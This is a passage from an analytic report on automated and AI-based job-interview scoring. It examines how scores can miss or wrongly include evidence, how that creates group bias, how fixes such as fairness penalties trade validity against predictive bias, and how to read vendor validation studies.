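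Researchers more often test whether machine scores add predictive value to an older measure. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Ashley Sylvara and colleagues tested whether machine scores from a chatbot interview predicted outcomes beyond what a personality questionnaire predicted. About 20 of their 120 tests gave a significant result, compared with six expected by chance. None of the significant results concerned job performance, and all the outcomes were self-reported. The results are some evidence that the scores are useful, but they do not show whether the scores left out something the human raters had seen.

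A score that converges well with established tests may still fail to predict outcomes. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* found that a chatbot's scores for extraversion and conscientiousness converged well with conventional tests but did not significantly predict real-world outcomes.

### Where a facet gets lost

Once a test suggests that a facet is missing, the developer has to find the step at which it disappeared. The question may never have elicited it, the predictors may have dropped it, or the model may have given it no weight. Each calls for a different repair. For an applicant's later revision of a plan, the signs would be these:

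| Where the facet was lost | What the developer finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Few answers mention a later revision | Ask how the new plan worked out |
| Predictors | Answers mention it, but removing it changes no predictor | Add a predictor |
| Weights | Removing it changes a predictor, but the score barely moves | Give the predictor a weight based on the definition |

Raters should score the edited answers too. If their ratings also stay the same, the model probably learned the omission from the raters, and retraining it on the same ratings will not help. With a prompted model, the separate ratings for each facet take the place of the predictors. If the system returns only one number, the developer cannot tell a dropped predictor from a missing weight.

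Sylvara and colleagues' study shows how evidence can be lost when the questions are asked. A chatbot asked 130 students and 88 working adults in the United States 15 questions about behaviour at work. Their typed answers averaged 48 words. In an earlier Swiss study that used the same questions, people interviewed face to face averaged 166 words, even though the interviewers had told them to be brief. The chatbot never asked for more detail, and if someone asked for clarification, it repeated the question. The researchers concluded that the short answers gave raters and machines too few cues.

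The comparison has several weaknesses. Speech contains filler words, the Swiss answers were translations, and the Swiss participants expected feedback on their performance. Short answers can also be complete, but 48 typed words leave little room to describe both a change and two revisions of a plan.

The raters' agreement did not reveal the problem. The average of three raters had a reliability of .85 for the students and .84 for the working adults, perhaps helped by discussion of their larger disagreements. The prompted model's scores correlated .68 and .73 with these ratings, so they explained about 54% and 63% of the reliable variation. A model trained on embeddings explained 36% and 52%. These percentages cover only what the raters could find in the same short answers. Anything the applicants left out is missing from both the scores and the ratings, so comparing the two cannot reveal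 it, even after adjusting for the ratings' reliability.

### Missing evidence and negative evidence

The rating scale for adaptability separates missing evidence from negative evidence, such as sticking to the old plan, which earns a 1. This distinction also affects the overall score.

Suppose the stock-code applicant earns a 5 for noticing and never mentions the schedule. If the system scores the missing facet as a 1, she averages 3, the same as someone who was mediocre on both facets. If it ignores the missing facet, she averages 5, more than the 4.5 she earned when she told the full story. Applicants could then gain by leaving out whatever they did less well.

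In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Khalid Alsayed tested systems that can withhold a decision. The study used 540 synthetic interview answers for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. A language model wrote each answer to contain positive, negative or insufficient evidence, in three different wordings. One system averaged scores from 1 to 4 and deferred when the average fell in the middle. Another classified the evidence on each of three criteria as positive, negative or insufficient. A third also checked that the quotations supporting each classification appeared in the answer. It advanced an applicant only if the evidence was positive on all three criteria, and rejected one only if the evidence was negative on at least one. A fourth added the requirement that equivalent wordings lead to the same decision.

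The final test consisted of 216 answers that had not been used to design the systems. Coverage is the share of answers on which a system made a decision, and disagreement is the share of those decisions that differed from a reference judgment.

| System | Coverage | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 71.30% | 1.95% (3 of 154) |
| Evidence classified | 92.59% | 4.50% (9 of 200) |
| Evidence classified, quotations checked | 90.28% | 4.10% (8 of 195) |
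| All of these, plus consistency across wordings | 85.19% | 3.80% (7 of 184) |

Classifying the evidence did not make the decisions more accurate by this measure. The system that classified evidence made 46 more decisions than the scores-only system, of which a net 40 agreed with the reference and six did not. Seven of its nine disagreements with the reference, including all six in which it wrongly advanced an applicant, involved answers written to lack evidence. The consistency rule withheld 11 further decisions, but ten of those had agreed with the reference.

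The reference judgments are the main weakness of the study. They came mostly from the same family of models that wrote the answers, and no independent human experts checked them. Seventy-two of the 216 answers were supposed to contain too little evidence, but the references deferred on only 22 answers. Either many of those 72 contained enough evidence, or the model wrongly judged the evidence sufficient. The answers also came from only 24 scenarios, which Alsayed wrote after seeing the results of an earlier round. With three to nine disagreements per system, the differences in the right-hand column could easily be due to chance. The study involved no real applicants, so it cannot show which system would lead to better hires.

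Deferring also helps only if somebody then collects the missing evidence. *Beyond the Resumé* (2026) describes an automated interviewer that continues until a judging model is confident about each part of the rubric. In one example, an applicant explained that a fraud-detection model listed on the résumé had never been deployed because of a compliance restructuring. The judging model withdrew the credit for that project but did not count it against the applicant.

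Follow-up questions that vary from person to person make an interview less structured. An employer can preserve some of the structure by asking every applicant the same follow-up for each facet, such as "How did the new plan work out, and did you change it again?" An applicant who still doesn't mention a later revision has at least had the chance to describe one.

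## When the two faults favour one group over another

Contamination and deficiency turn into bias when groups differ on what a score wrongly includes or leaves out. In the two-facet example, adaptability is C1 + C2 (noticing plus adjusting), L is the length of the answer, and C1, C2 and L each have a variance of 1 within each group. Suppose that group B is as adaptable as group A but gives answers half a standard deviation shorter. The score C1 + C2 + L has a standard deviation of √3, so B's average falls .5/√3, or .29, standard deviations below A's, entirely because its answers are shorter.

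Suppose instead that both groups give equally long answers, but B is half a standard deviation better at adjusting plans. Adaptability has a standard deviation of √2, so B's true advantage is .5/√2, or .35 standard deviations. A score of C1 alone shows none of this advantage.

The table shows what happens if the groups are the same size and an employer hires the top 10% of all applicants.

| How the groups differ | Score | True gap | Gap in scores | Hired from A | Hired from B |
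|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B gives shorter answers | C1 + C2 + L | 0 | .29 against B | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| B adjusts plans better | C1 | .35 for B | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| B adjusts plans better | C1 + C2 | .35 for B | .35 for B | 7% | 13% |

In the first case, an employer using an uncontaminated score would hire 10% of each group, so giving credit for length cuts group B's hires by a quarter.

The two faults can also cancel out. If B gives shorter answers and adjusts plans better, each by half a standard deviation, the two groups have the same average on C1 + C2 + L. A developer who saw this would have no reason to look for the missing gap of .35.

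### Group differences and measurement bias

Hiring with the complete score, C1 + C2, selects about half as many people from group A as from group B, so it fails the four-fifths rule. C1 alone passes the rule perfectly, but it is the score with measurement bias. Among applicants with the same total adaptability, those in group B owe more of it to adjusting plans, so they average a quarter of a standard deviation lower on C1, which measures only noticing.

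The professional standards for testing do not treat a difference in group averages as proof of bias. Booth and colleagues note that a measure of height is not biased just because it shows that men are taller on average. A difference is still a reason to look harder for contamination and deficiency. An employer may also decide that a competency on which groups differ is the wrong basis for hiring, but that is a judgment about the construct, not about how well the score measures it.

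In *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, Tay, Woo and colleagues apply the same definition to trained models, using human ratings or questionnaire scores in place of the construct. The definition also covers unequal accuracy.

Unequal accuracy can do harm even when average scores are equal. Suppose that the groups are identical, but the predictor for adjusting a plan responds only to phrases that group A uses, so everyone in group B gets an average mark for that facet. A's scores then equal C1 + C2 and correlate 1.00 with adaptability, while B's equal C1 and correlate .71. The averages match, but B's scores are bunched around the middle because the scoring underrates its strongest applicants and overrates its weakest. As a result, the top 10% includes 13.8% of group A and only 6.2% of group B.

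### Where the bias can enter

Tay and colleagues trace bias through the steps that lead from a person to a score. Four of their sources lie in the data and the last in training. For adaptability, they might look like this:

| Source | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Raters mark down accented answers | Compare raters from different backgrounds on the same answers |
| Setting | One group is more used to talking about its successes on camera | Compare adaptability in interviews with adaptability at work |
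| Behaviour | One group says "we changed the plan" where another says "I changed the plan" | Have people count both kinds of statement in each group |
| Measurement of behaviour | Software garbles "stock codes" in some accents | Compare the software's counts with people's counts |
| Training | Developers fit different weights for each group | Compare the predictors and weights |

Tay and colleagues recommend checking the sources in this order because an early fault affects the later steps. For example, if raters mark down accented answers, two groups matched on their ratings will not be equally adaptable, and any difference in how they talk will be hard to interpret.

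Tay and colleagues list training as a source of bias, which seems to contradict the argument of Booth and colleagues that a model with fixed rules cannot be one. Booth is an author of both papers, and the two positions are closer than they seem. Tay and colleagues are referring to a developer's decision to let a model use different predictors or weights for different groups. They regard such a model as biased even if its scores are equally accurate for each group, because it measures the groups differently.

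Tay and colleagues also take seriously the argument for using different weights for different groups. If one group says "we" where another says "I", different weights may be the only way to measure the same behaviour in both. They do not settle the question, but they are more willing to accept different weights for two ways of saying the same thing than, say, scoring one group on words and another on facial movements. US law largely settles the matter, because it bars scoring job applicants differently by race or sex.

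### Comparing scores with ratings

Tay and colleagues describe four ways to test a finished model:

- compare the scores of people from different groups at several levels of the ratings;
- compare the gap between groups in the ratings with the gap in the scores;
- compare the correlation between scores and ratings in each group;
- predict the scores from the ratings, the group and the product of the two.

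Regressing the model's scores on human ratings for each group is the most informative check. Suppose the ratings measure the construct perfectly. If group B gives shorter answers and the model rewards length, B might score half a point lower than group A at every rating. If the model misses B's way of describing a plan, a one-point rise in the rating might add a full point to A's scores but only half a point to B's. A comparison of average scores detects the length problem but not the missed phrases.

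All four tests, like the comparison in the first section, miss any bias that a model copies from the raters. They can also reject a fair score. If B gives shorter answers and the raters reward length, the ratings have a gap of .29. The clean score, C1 + C2, has no gap but fails, because Tay and colleagues count both narrowing and widening a gap in the ratings as bias. That rule is right when the ratings are right, but here it would lead a developer to reject the unbiased score.

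Random error in the ratings can make an accurate score look biased. Suppose that one group is truly half a standard deviation more adaptable, that the ratings have a reliability of .64, and that the automated score measures adaptability perfectly. Among people with equal ratings, the stronger group will still score higher by (1 − .64) × .5, or .18 of a standard deviation, because a high rating in the weaker group is more often inflated by chance. A developer should therefore expect some apparent bias whenever true averages differ, and should estimate its size before attributing any of it to the model.

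Booth and colleagues ran several of these tests on their mock interviews with college students. Whichever sex was ahead in the ratings was further ahead in the scores, both for hireability, described in the first section, and for the other attributes. Women led on every attribute in the table except emotional stability.

| Attribute | Accuracy | Gap in ratings | Gap if only the spread narrows | Gap in machine scores |
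|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .34 | .13 | .38 | .39 |
| Emotional stability | .31 | .36 | 1.16 | .66 |
| Conscientiousness | .33 | .34 | 1.03 | .61 |
| Extraversion | .47 | .09 | .19 | .49 |
| Perceived intelligence | .40 | .06 | .15 | .29 |
| Hireability | .43 | .11 | .26 | .37 |

The fourth column is a calculation that Booth and colleagues did not make. A model that explains only part of the variation in ratings predicts values near the average. If it is well fitted, the standard deviation of its scores is roughly its accuracy multiplied by the standard deviation of the ratings. If the predictors also indicate sex, as voice measures do, the model can reproduce the whole difference between the sexes in rating points. The gap in the model's scores is then the gap in the ratings divided by the accuracy, with both gaps measured in standard deviations. For hireability this is .11/.43, or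 .26.

This mechanism could account for all of the widening on openness, and it predicts more widening than occurred on emotional stability and conscientiousness. The other three gaps grew by more than it predicts. But with about 190 men in the sample, the gaps in the ratings are uncertain by about .09, and dividing by the accuracy more than doubles that uncertainty, so only extraversion stands out, and only slightly.

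The effect on hiring is real whatever its cause, because employers hire from the top of the ranking. If they hired the top 10% on conscientiousness, men's hiring rate would be .36 of women's using the ratings and .14 using the machine's scores. For hireability, the ratio fell from 1 using the ratings to .7 using the machine's scores. A ratio of .7 would breach the four-fifths rule, but with about 50 hires it could easily arise by chance. The largest differences in accuracy could also easily arise by chance. They were .42 for women against .54 for men on extraversion, and .34 against .23 on conscientiousness.

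A weak model can therefore enlarge a group difference without any new prejudice. It needs only ratings that differ between groups and predictors that reveal group membership, which need not be voice measures. Rottman, Gardner and colleagues point out in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* that if men receive lower performance ratings, the phrase "my husband" can become a useful predictor because the speaker is probably a woman.

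### Biased transcripts and unbiased scores

Bias is easiest to demonstrate in speech recognition, because anyone can compare the transcript with the recording. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024), a review of algorithmic bias in hiring, reports that the services used to transcribe interviews are less accurate for people with accents and for Black speakers.

Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2024), in *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection*, tested whether worse transcripts produce biased scores, using two samples of mock video interviews, of 1,014 and 414 people. They transcribed the interviews in five ways, once by hand and four times with software, and trained and tested scoring models on each set of transcripts. They compared native English speakers with people who spoke English as a second language, men with women, and White interviewees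 with people of colour and, separately, with Black interviewees.

The commercial services were biased in nearly all of these comparisons, some much more than others, but the scores were not. Neither the accuracy of the models nor the gaps between groups changed meaningfully between the ratings and the machine's scores.

The most likely explanation is that interview answers are redundant. Suppose an applicant mentions the change to the delivery schedule three times, and the software's errors on each mention are independent. At the error rates from Amazon's simulation, it would get all three mentions wrong for 0.9% of Chinese-accented speakers (21% of words wrong) and 0.1% of American-accented ones (11%). Many errors also fall on words such as "the", which carry no evidence. Since the researchers trained each model on the kind of transcript it would later score, a model could also learn to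 rely on words that the software usually transcribes correctly.

If redundancy is the reason, the result may not extend to every scoring system. If an applicant says only once that she noticed the stock codes would not match, a predictor that looks for an early sign would miss it 21% of the time in one group and 11% in the other. Errors are also less independent than the calculation assumes, since software that transcribes "codes" as "coats" will probably do so every time. Narrow predictors chosen from theory could therefore be more vulnerable to transcription errors than a model that spreads its weight over the whole answer. A developer who uses them should score hand-corrected transcripts from each group and compare.

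The test concerned changes between the ratings and the scores, so if the raters marked down people who spoke English as a second language, the models could have copied this without failing. Small biases may also have gone unnoticed. If a fifth of the 414 people in the smaller sample were second-language speakers, the difference in accuracy between them and the rest would have a standard error of about .10.

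None of the comparisons involved disability. The Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Hiring Tools Racist and Ableist?* (2023) noted that if one-way interview software understands people with speech impairments less well, this would amount to disability discrimination, which is illegal in the United States. *Automated Assessment of Word- and Sentence-Level Speech Intelligibility* compared OpenAI's Whisper with human listeners. Among English speakers without Down syndrome, Whisper agreed with the listeners more often when the listeners found the speaker easier to understand, but there was no such relationship among English speakers with Down syndrome. A recruiter who understands an applicant easily therefore can't assume that the software does too. The study used single words and sentences, which lack the redundancy of a long answer, so its results apply more directly to transcripts than to interview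 scores.

### What a repair removes

Once a developer finds a gap between groups, the most direct ways to reduce it are to standardise scores separately within each group or to build a separate model for each. American law prohibits both in hiring, so researchers have concentrated on methods that use applicants' group membership only while training the model. Three common methods are removing predictors linked to the group, penalising the model for group differences, and rebalancing the training data.

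The two-facet example shows the risk in the first two methods. Suppose the raters reward length, so that the ratings equal C1 + C2 + L, and the model has a predictor for each part. The developer either removes the predictor on which the groups differ or penalises the gap so heavily that the model gives that predictor no weight. Both methods have the same result in this simple case.

| Where the groups differ | Score after the repair | Convergence | Correlation with adaptability |
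|---|---|---|---|
| (Before any repair) | C1 + C2 + L | 1.00 | .82 |
| Length of answers | C1 + C2 | .82 | 1.00 |
| Adjusting a plan | C1 + L | .82 | .50 |

The repair closes the gap between the groups and lowers convergence to .82 whether the groups differ in the length of their answers or in how well they adjust plans, so the developer sees the same result in both cases. If they differ in length, the repair removes contamination and leaves a perfect score. If they differ in how well they adjust plans, it creates deficiency and leaves the worst score in the report's first table.

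Only evidence about the source of the gap can separate the two cases. For instance, judges who do not know the applicants' groups could rate noticing and adjusting from transcripts edited to equal length. A theory of the competency also helps, because it can justify dropping a predictor whether or not that predictor contributes to the gap. Hickman and colleagues argue in their review that structured interviews are meant to evaluate people's answers, so scoring voice or facial movement contaminates the score and ignoring the words makes it deficient. A developer who accepts this would leave out smiles even if men and women smiled equally often.

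### Removing predictors and penalising gaps

Rottman and colleagues, who worked for HireVue, compared the two methods in 2023 on interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs. The organisation hired 13,518 of them and later rated their performance with a single question. The model predicted those ratings from 16,285 inputs, of which 15,517 recorded whether an applicant had used a particular word and 768 came from an embedding. Its target was job performance, not a competency, and the study measured its validity as the correlation between its scores and the ratings.

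To remove predictors, Rottman and colleagues ranked them by their contribution to group differences relative to their contribution to the prediction. They dropped the worst 100, retrained the model and repeated this 40 times. For the penalty, they changed the quantity minimised in training, which is ordinarily the prediction error plus a term that discourages large weights. They added a third term, the squared difference between each group's average score and the overall average, multiplied by a number β that sets how much the difference matters. Both methods covered ethnicity, age and gender at once.

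The table shows the results for Black and White applicants. The last column gives predictive bias, which is how far, in standard deviations, the model's scores overpredict Black teachers' later performance ratings.

| Repair | Gap in scores | Validity | Overprediction for Black teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .62 | .56 | .13 |
| 1,000 predictors removed | .34 | .51 | .29 |
| 4,000 predictors removed | .07 | .42 | .42 |
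| Penalty, β = 0.3 | .41 | .54 | .24 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | .24 | .52 | .33 |
| Penalty, β = 100 | .05 | .48 | .42 |

The penalty is clearly the better method. It closes the gap with less loss of validity because it can reduce a predictor's weight slightly, whereas removal must either keep the predictor or drop it entirely. Validity also falls little at first. With β at 0.3, a third of the gap disappears and validity falls by only .013.

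Neither method avoids predictive bias. Black teachers' performance ratings averaged .44 of a standard deviation below White teachers'. A score can account for roughly its own gap multiplied by its validity. For the strongest penalty, that is .05 × .48, or .02. The remaining .42 appears as overprediction of Black teachers' performance.

Whether this is a fault depends on the performance ratings. If the gap of .44 reflects prejudice among those who rated the teachers, the penalty has removed contamination that the original model had copied from the ratings, and the "overprediction" is a more accurate estimate than the rating. If the gap reflects real differences in teaching, the penalty has made the score deficient. Rottman and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but their data cannot settle the question because they have only one rating per teacher. They also inferred applicants' ethnicity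 with software that was right 87% of the time, which probably made the measured gaps slightly smaller.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, show that the problem is general. They proved that a flexible model which hires the best people it can, while keeping the groups' hiring rates within a required ratio, ends up ranking applicants by

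expected performance + λ × probability of belonging to the minority group

where both quantities are estimated from the applicant's predictors, and λ grows as the requirement gets stricter. The model may not use an applicant's actual group, so it has to guess from the predictors and give a bonus for resemblance. Since members of the minority resemble their group more on average, they get a larger bonus, and the scores overpredict their performance. The only exceptions are when λ is zero, because the ordinary model already meets the requirement, and when the predictors contain no information about the group at all.

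In the terms of this report, the bonus is contamination that the developer adds on purpose. It can also favour a weaker applicant over a stronger one from the same group. Suppose that λ is .5 and that two minority applicants compete for one job. One has an expected performance of 3.5 but gives answers typical of the majority, so the model estimates a .2 probability that she belongs to the minority. The other has an expected performance of 3.3 and a probability of .9. Their scores are 3.60 and 3.75, so the first applicant loses a job that she would have won without the bonus.

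In the researchers' simulations, when the minority's hiring rate had to be at least .7 of the majority's, more than 20% of the minority applicants whom an ordinary model would have selected were rejected. Raising the required ratio from .3 to .7 lowered validity from .48 to .37. In 90% of the 4,320 simulated cases, knowing an applicant's group significantly improved the prediction of performance from the model's scores, which is the usual sign of predictive bias. The bias also appeared in real test results from a large company's entry-level applicants, although the two groups' average performance there differed by only .11 of a standard deviation.

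The proof assumes that the performance measure is correct. If supervisors underrate minority employees, an ordinary model is the biased one and some correction is justified. The bonus is still a poor correction, because it depends on how much an applicant sounds like other members of the group, not on how much the supervisors' prejudice would have lowered that applicant's rating.

Zhang and colleagues add that a linear model is free of predictive bias if every one of its predictors is. But when Rottman and colleagues used a linear model to score interviews, its predictive bias still grew. A model with more than 16,000 words and embedding values as predictors is unlikely to meet the condition, because every predictor would have to relate to performance in the same way for every group. The condition is easier to meet with a short list of predictors that a developer can check individually.

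### Rebalancing the training data

Another study in the same article, led by Louis Hickman, changed the training data, not the model. The data came from 2,501 applicants to a service company, who had answered five recorded questions and filled in a questionnaire. The models predicted whether the company had passed each applicant to the next stage. The company had passed Black applicants at .77 of the rate for White applicants, and Hispanic applicants at .62. The researchers repeated the records of successful Black and Hispanic applicants until the pass rates in the training data were equal or reversed, then tested the models on applicants whose data they had not altered.

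Equalising the pass rates in training had a small effect. For the most accurate combination of interview answers and questionnaire, it raised the Black–White ratio from .72 to .75 and the Hispanic–White ratio from .61 to .65, while accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%. Also giving each group the same number of records added only about .01 to the ratios. Artificial applicants, made by blending real ones, worked about as well as copies of real ones.

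The two-facet example suggests why rebalancing the data by repeating records does so little. If the ratings equal C1 + C2 + L, they do so for every applicant, however many times a record appears. A model with predictors for all three parts will weight them equally before and after rebalancing, and group B will still lose .29 for its shorter answers. Rebalancing can help only to the extent that the model was using group-related words as a stand-in for the group itself. It therefore removes little contamination, but for the same reason it is less likely than a penalty to create deficiency.

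Collecting more interviews from an under-represented group can add phrases to the training data, which copying the few existing recordings cannot do. If a model was trained almost entirely on people who say "I changed the plan", new recordings can train it to count "we changed the plan" as evidence too.

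## Reading a validation report

Most employers that buy an interview scoring system can't run the tests in the last three sections, because the vendor holds the recordings, the ratings and the model. They have to judge the system from the vendor's validation report, which usually contains a few correlations and some comparisons between groups.

*Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments*, published in 2024 by Joshua Liff and colleagues, is one of the fullest reports of this kind. Four of the five authors worked at HireVue. The system has 15 models, each scoring one competency, such as adaptability, dependability or problem solving, from the transcript. The team left out voice and facial movement, partly because such predictors can widen group differences.

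Each model receives an indicator for every word in its training answers, plus 768 numbers from a RoBERTa embedding. The adaptability model has 9,175 predictors and learned from 2,829 answers to 12 questions. Theory determined the competencies, the questions and the rating scales, but not the predictors. Liff and colleagues kept every word-based predictor to match the raters as closely as possible.

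### What the psychologists checked

Fifteen psychologists rated how far the definition of each competency overlapped with descriptors in O*NET, the American government's database of occupations. Composure, for example, matched the descriptor for stress tolerance. The median reliability of their ratings was .96, but this is the reliability of the average across all 15 psychologists. The formula used earlier for Amazon's raters implies a reliability of about .62 for a single psychologist.

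The result is evidence that the definitions match terms in common use. The psychologists did not judge any predictors, so their agreement cannot rule out contamination or deficiency in the scores. Two psychologists also had to agree that each interview question would bring out the intended behaviour, which gives some protection against deficiency at the question stage.

The published definitions are more useful to an employer than the agreement figure. HireVue's adaptability scale covers four behaviours: seeing the positive in change, seeking to understand it, adjusting to it and driving it. For the warehouse employer, the score is deficient because no anchor covers noticing early signs, and contaminated because it rewards a positive attitude. An applicant who thought the new ordering software was a mistake, but rewrote the delivery schedule in time, could lose marks for attitude. The raters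 gave each answer one overall rating, so the employer cannot ask for a score that leaves out the unwanted parts.

### Convergence and retest

Thirty people with little experience of rating interviews scored the answers after training. At least two rated each answer, and the reliability of their average was .66. Even a perfect score could therefore correlate with the ratings at no more than √.66, or .81. The models' average correlation with the ratings was also .66, so they explained about two thirds of the reliable variation in the ratings.

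The unexplained third could be deficiency, but some of it may be the raters' reactions to voices and faces, since the raters watched the videos and the models received only text. Convergence also can't be used to detect contamination that the models learned from the raters. Liff and colleagues report no correlation between the scores and answer length, although word indicators tend to reflect length.

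An employer should also ask which answers the team used for testing. Liff and colleagues describe setting aside a tenth of the answers at a time, but they don't mention setting aside whole questions. The training data therefore probably included many answers to the same questions as the test answers, and convergence may be lower for questions that were not in the training data.

To measure stability, the team found applicants who took an assessment of the same competency twice, on average 44 days apart. Across 181,745 pairs of scores, the average correlation was .72, ranging from .51 for safety to .82 for communication. The scores are therefore not mostly noise. But a score contaminated by fluency can be just as stable, because a fluent speaker is fluent in both interviews.

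The .72 retest correlation is too low to correct convergence for noise in the machine's scores. Retest correlations fall partly because applicants give different answers the second time, whereas the raters and the model judged the same answers. The corrected value, .66/√(.66 × .72), or .96, is therefore too high and would make the models look almost free of deficiency.

### Why different competencies get similar scores

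Scores for different competencies correlated .58 on average across 34 organisations. Liff and colleagues compare this with the convergence of .66 and find that convergence was significantly higher for 13 of the 15 competencies. The two figures measure different things, so the narrow gap between them can mislead. The .66 is the correlation between human and machine scores for the same answer, and rater error lowers it. Rater error doesn't affect the .58, because that is the correlation between two machine scores, usually for different answers.

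Retest correlations are a fairer comparison because they also come from two machine scores. Scores for the same competency in two interviews correlate at .72, and scores for different competencies in one interview correlate at .58. Part of that overlap comes from Communication, which correlates at .74 with the other competencies. Without it, the averages from the published tables fall to about .68 for retests and .54 for different competencies. Dividing .54 by .68 gives .79, which estimates how strongly the stable parts of two different competency scores correlate.

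The adaptability score, for example, correlates .74 with the adaptability score from another interview and .72 with the communication score from the same interview. An employer who pays for both scores gets less separate information than their names suggest.

Liff and colleagues offer several explanations for why the competency scores correlate. The competencies may really overlap, since conscientious people tend to be dependable, show initiative and follow safety rules. Interview scores in general tend to rise and fall together. The models also share many of the same words as predictors. Raters scored communication on every answer alongside the competency the question was about, and an applicant who can't explain clearly gives less evidence of anything else. The team concludes that the shared method probably has a strong effect.

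The team may have added to the overlap by training RoBERTa to predict the communication ratings before computing the embeddings. All 15 models therefore started from embeddings tuned to how well an applicant communicates. Liff and colleagues suggest that future research examine tuning on a single competency.

Different tests would separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
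|---|---|---|
| The competencies really overlap | Have supervisors rate each competency at work | Supervisors' ratings, taken from different people for each competency, correlate about as highly as the machine's scores |
| Applicants have a general style of answering | Add neutral questions | Scores on the neutral questions correlate with every competency |
| The communication ratings spread into other scores | Retrain the embedding without them | Correlations between competencies fall, but convergence barely changes |
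| The models share predictors | Remove words that several models use | Correlations between competencies fall |

Only real overlap is harmless. The other three would mean that something besides adaptability contaminates the adaptability score.

The published data don't show whether people also see the competencies as overlapping, because no applicant has human ratings on more than one competency besides communication. The team used each interview for only one competency, a sensible precaution to keep one answer from influencing the rating of another.

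Some of the overlap between competencies may be avoidable. In Couvillion's comparison of prompted and trained models, the prompted models also separated the competencies better. But the test sample was only 103 part-time MBA students in China, and the trained models were not HireVue's.

### Small gaps between groups

Liff and colleagues report that no group scored more than .14 of a standard deviation below its comparison group on any competency, and that the average gap was .01. Gaps in the human ratings were also small, averaging .02, so the models had little group difference to reproduce.

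These figures are weak evidence about contamination or deficiency, because the team trained the models with a penalty for group gaps. Such a penalty can close a gap either by removing contamination or by creating deficiency. Software guessed applicants' ethnicity, as in Rottman and colleagues' study, so the true gaps may be slightly larger than reported.

The .14 also comes from the large sample that supplied the training interviews. In the organisations that supplied job outcomes, the largest gap was .20, between Black and White applicants for maintenance jobs. A gap of that size can matter when an employer is very selective. If scores follow a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, a cutoff that passes 10% of White applicants would pass 6.9% of Black applicants, a ratio of .69, below the four-fifths threshold. A cutoff that passes half of White applicants would give a ratio of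 .84. A report that calls a gap minimal should state the hiring rate it assumes.

### Job outcomes

The strongest part of the report compares scores with later or current job performance in five organisations:

| Job | Competencies scored | Outcome | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance sales, call centre | Drive for results | Revenue relative to marketing cost | 228 | .27 |
| Retail call centre | Adaptability and four others | Quality assurance score | 165 | .23 |
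| Insurance call centre | Communication and four others | Customer survey | 259 | .26 |
| Maintenance | Safety | Supervisor's rating | 292 | .20 |
| Insurance call centre | Composure and problem solving | Supervisor's rating | 180 | .23 |

The weighted average is .24, uncorrected for range restriction or unreliable outcomes. Liff and colleagues compare it with an uncorrected .32 for structured interviews scored by people. No organisation collected human ratings of the same interviews, so nobody can tell whether people would have predicted these outcomes better, which would have been a sign of construct deficiency in the automated scores.

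The correlations are consistent and come from real employees, so the scores contain something relevant to the work, but the correlations do not establish what it is. Four of the five jobs were in call centres, where speaking clearly is part of the work. A score labelled adaptability that mostly reflected communication could predict performance there and still mislead the warehouse employer. Only one sample included an adaptability score, and the team averaged it with four other scores.

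### A commercial tool and professional recruiters

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence on a tool of this kind in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They don't name the vendor, but the tool is probably the same HireVue system or a later version, because it also combines RoBERTa, word indicators and ridge regression, and the acknowledgements thank Josh Liff.

The researchers advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. Only 40% of those invited to record an interview did so, compared with 68% for the live interview, while 85% of those with no interview confirmed they were still interested. The tool therefore scored only people who were willing to record an interview, and no check on the scores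 can correct for that selection.

The tool and four professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 interviews on the same scale. The tool's scores correlated .43 with the recruiters', well below the .66 that HireVue's models achieved with the company's own raters. Averaging over five questions should have raised the figure. The recruiters' scores correlated .66 with one another, so the tool explained about 28% of the reliable variation in them. The most likely reason for the lower correlation is that a model learns the habits of the raters who trained it as well as the competency, though the recruiters had habits of their own.

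The recruiters' scores for one question correlated more than .80 with their scores for the others, while the tool's correlated only .49 to .56. Avery and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, meaning that recruiters judged later answers by the first. But the recruiters' scores for later questions correlated just as highly with one another, so a general impression of the applicant would explain the pattern equally well. Under either explanation, the recruiters barely distinguished the competencies. The tool separated them better, probably in part because HireVue has raters judge one answer per interview.

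The tool and the recruiters also favoured different groups. In the table, "minority" means underrepresented minorities in the technology industry, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants. Gaps are in standard deviations.

| | All scored applicants | Tool | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's average minus men's | | +.25 | −.11 |
| Minority average minus others' | | +.19 | −.14 |
| Men in the top 10% | 59% | 42% | 63% |
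| Minority applicants in the top 10% | 32% | 42% | 30% |

The gap between men and women in the recruiters' results could be due to chance. Neither column is evidence of bias by itself, because nobody knows how the groups differ on the competencies. Women were also less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, so those who did may have been unusually strong candidates.

A year later, the researchers found the LinkedIn profiles of about 80% of the applicants. An increase of one standard deviation in the tool's score was associated with a 7.2-percentage-point rise in the share who had a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. When the researchers used both scores together, the tool's effect hardly changed and the recruiters' fell to 0.9 points. The recruiters had therefore noticed little relevant to this outcome that the tool had missed, which is mild evidence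 against deficiency.

Avery and colleagues conclude that the tool predicts success substantially better than recruiters do. The advantage is plausible but small in absolute terms. The tool's score explained 2.0% of the variation in who got a new job, and the recruiters' score explained 0.6%, equivalent to correlations of about .14 and .08. In the direct comparisons, the tool's lead was significant at the 5% level only for holding a senior job title, an outcome the researchers had not specified in advance.

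Getting a job is also a contaminated measure of merit. Other employers decided who got these jobs, mostly after interviews of their own. If interviewers everywhere reward fluent speakers, a score that is higher for fluent speakers will predict who gets hired, whether or not they do the work better. The study is good evidence that the tool's scores predict who gets hired, but much weaker evidence that its adaptability score measures adaptability.

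### What a report should contain

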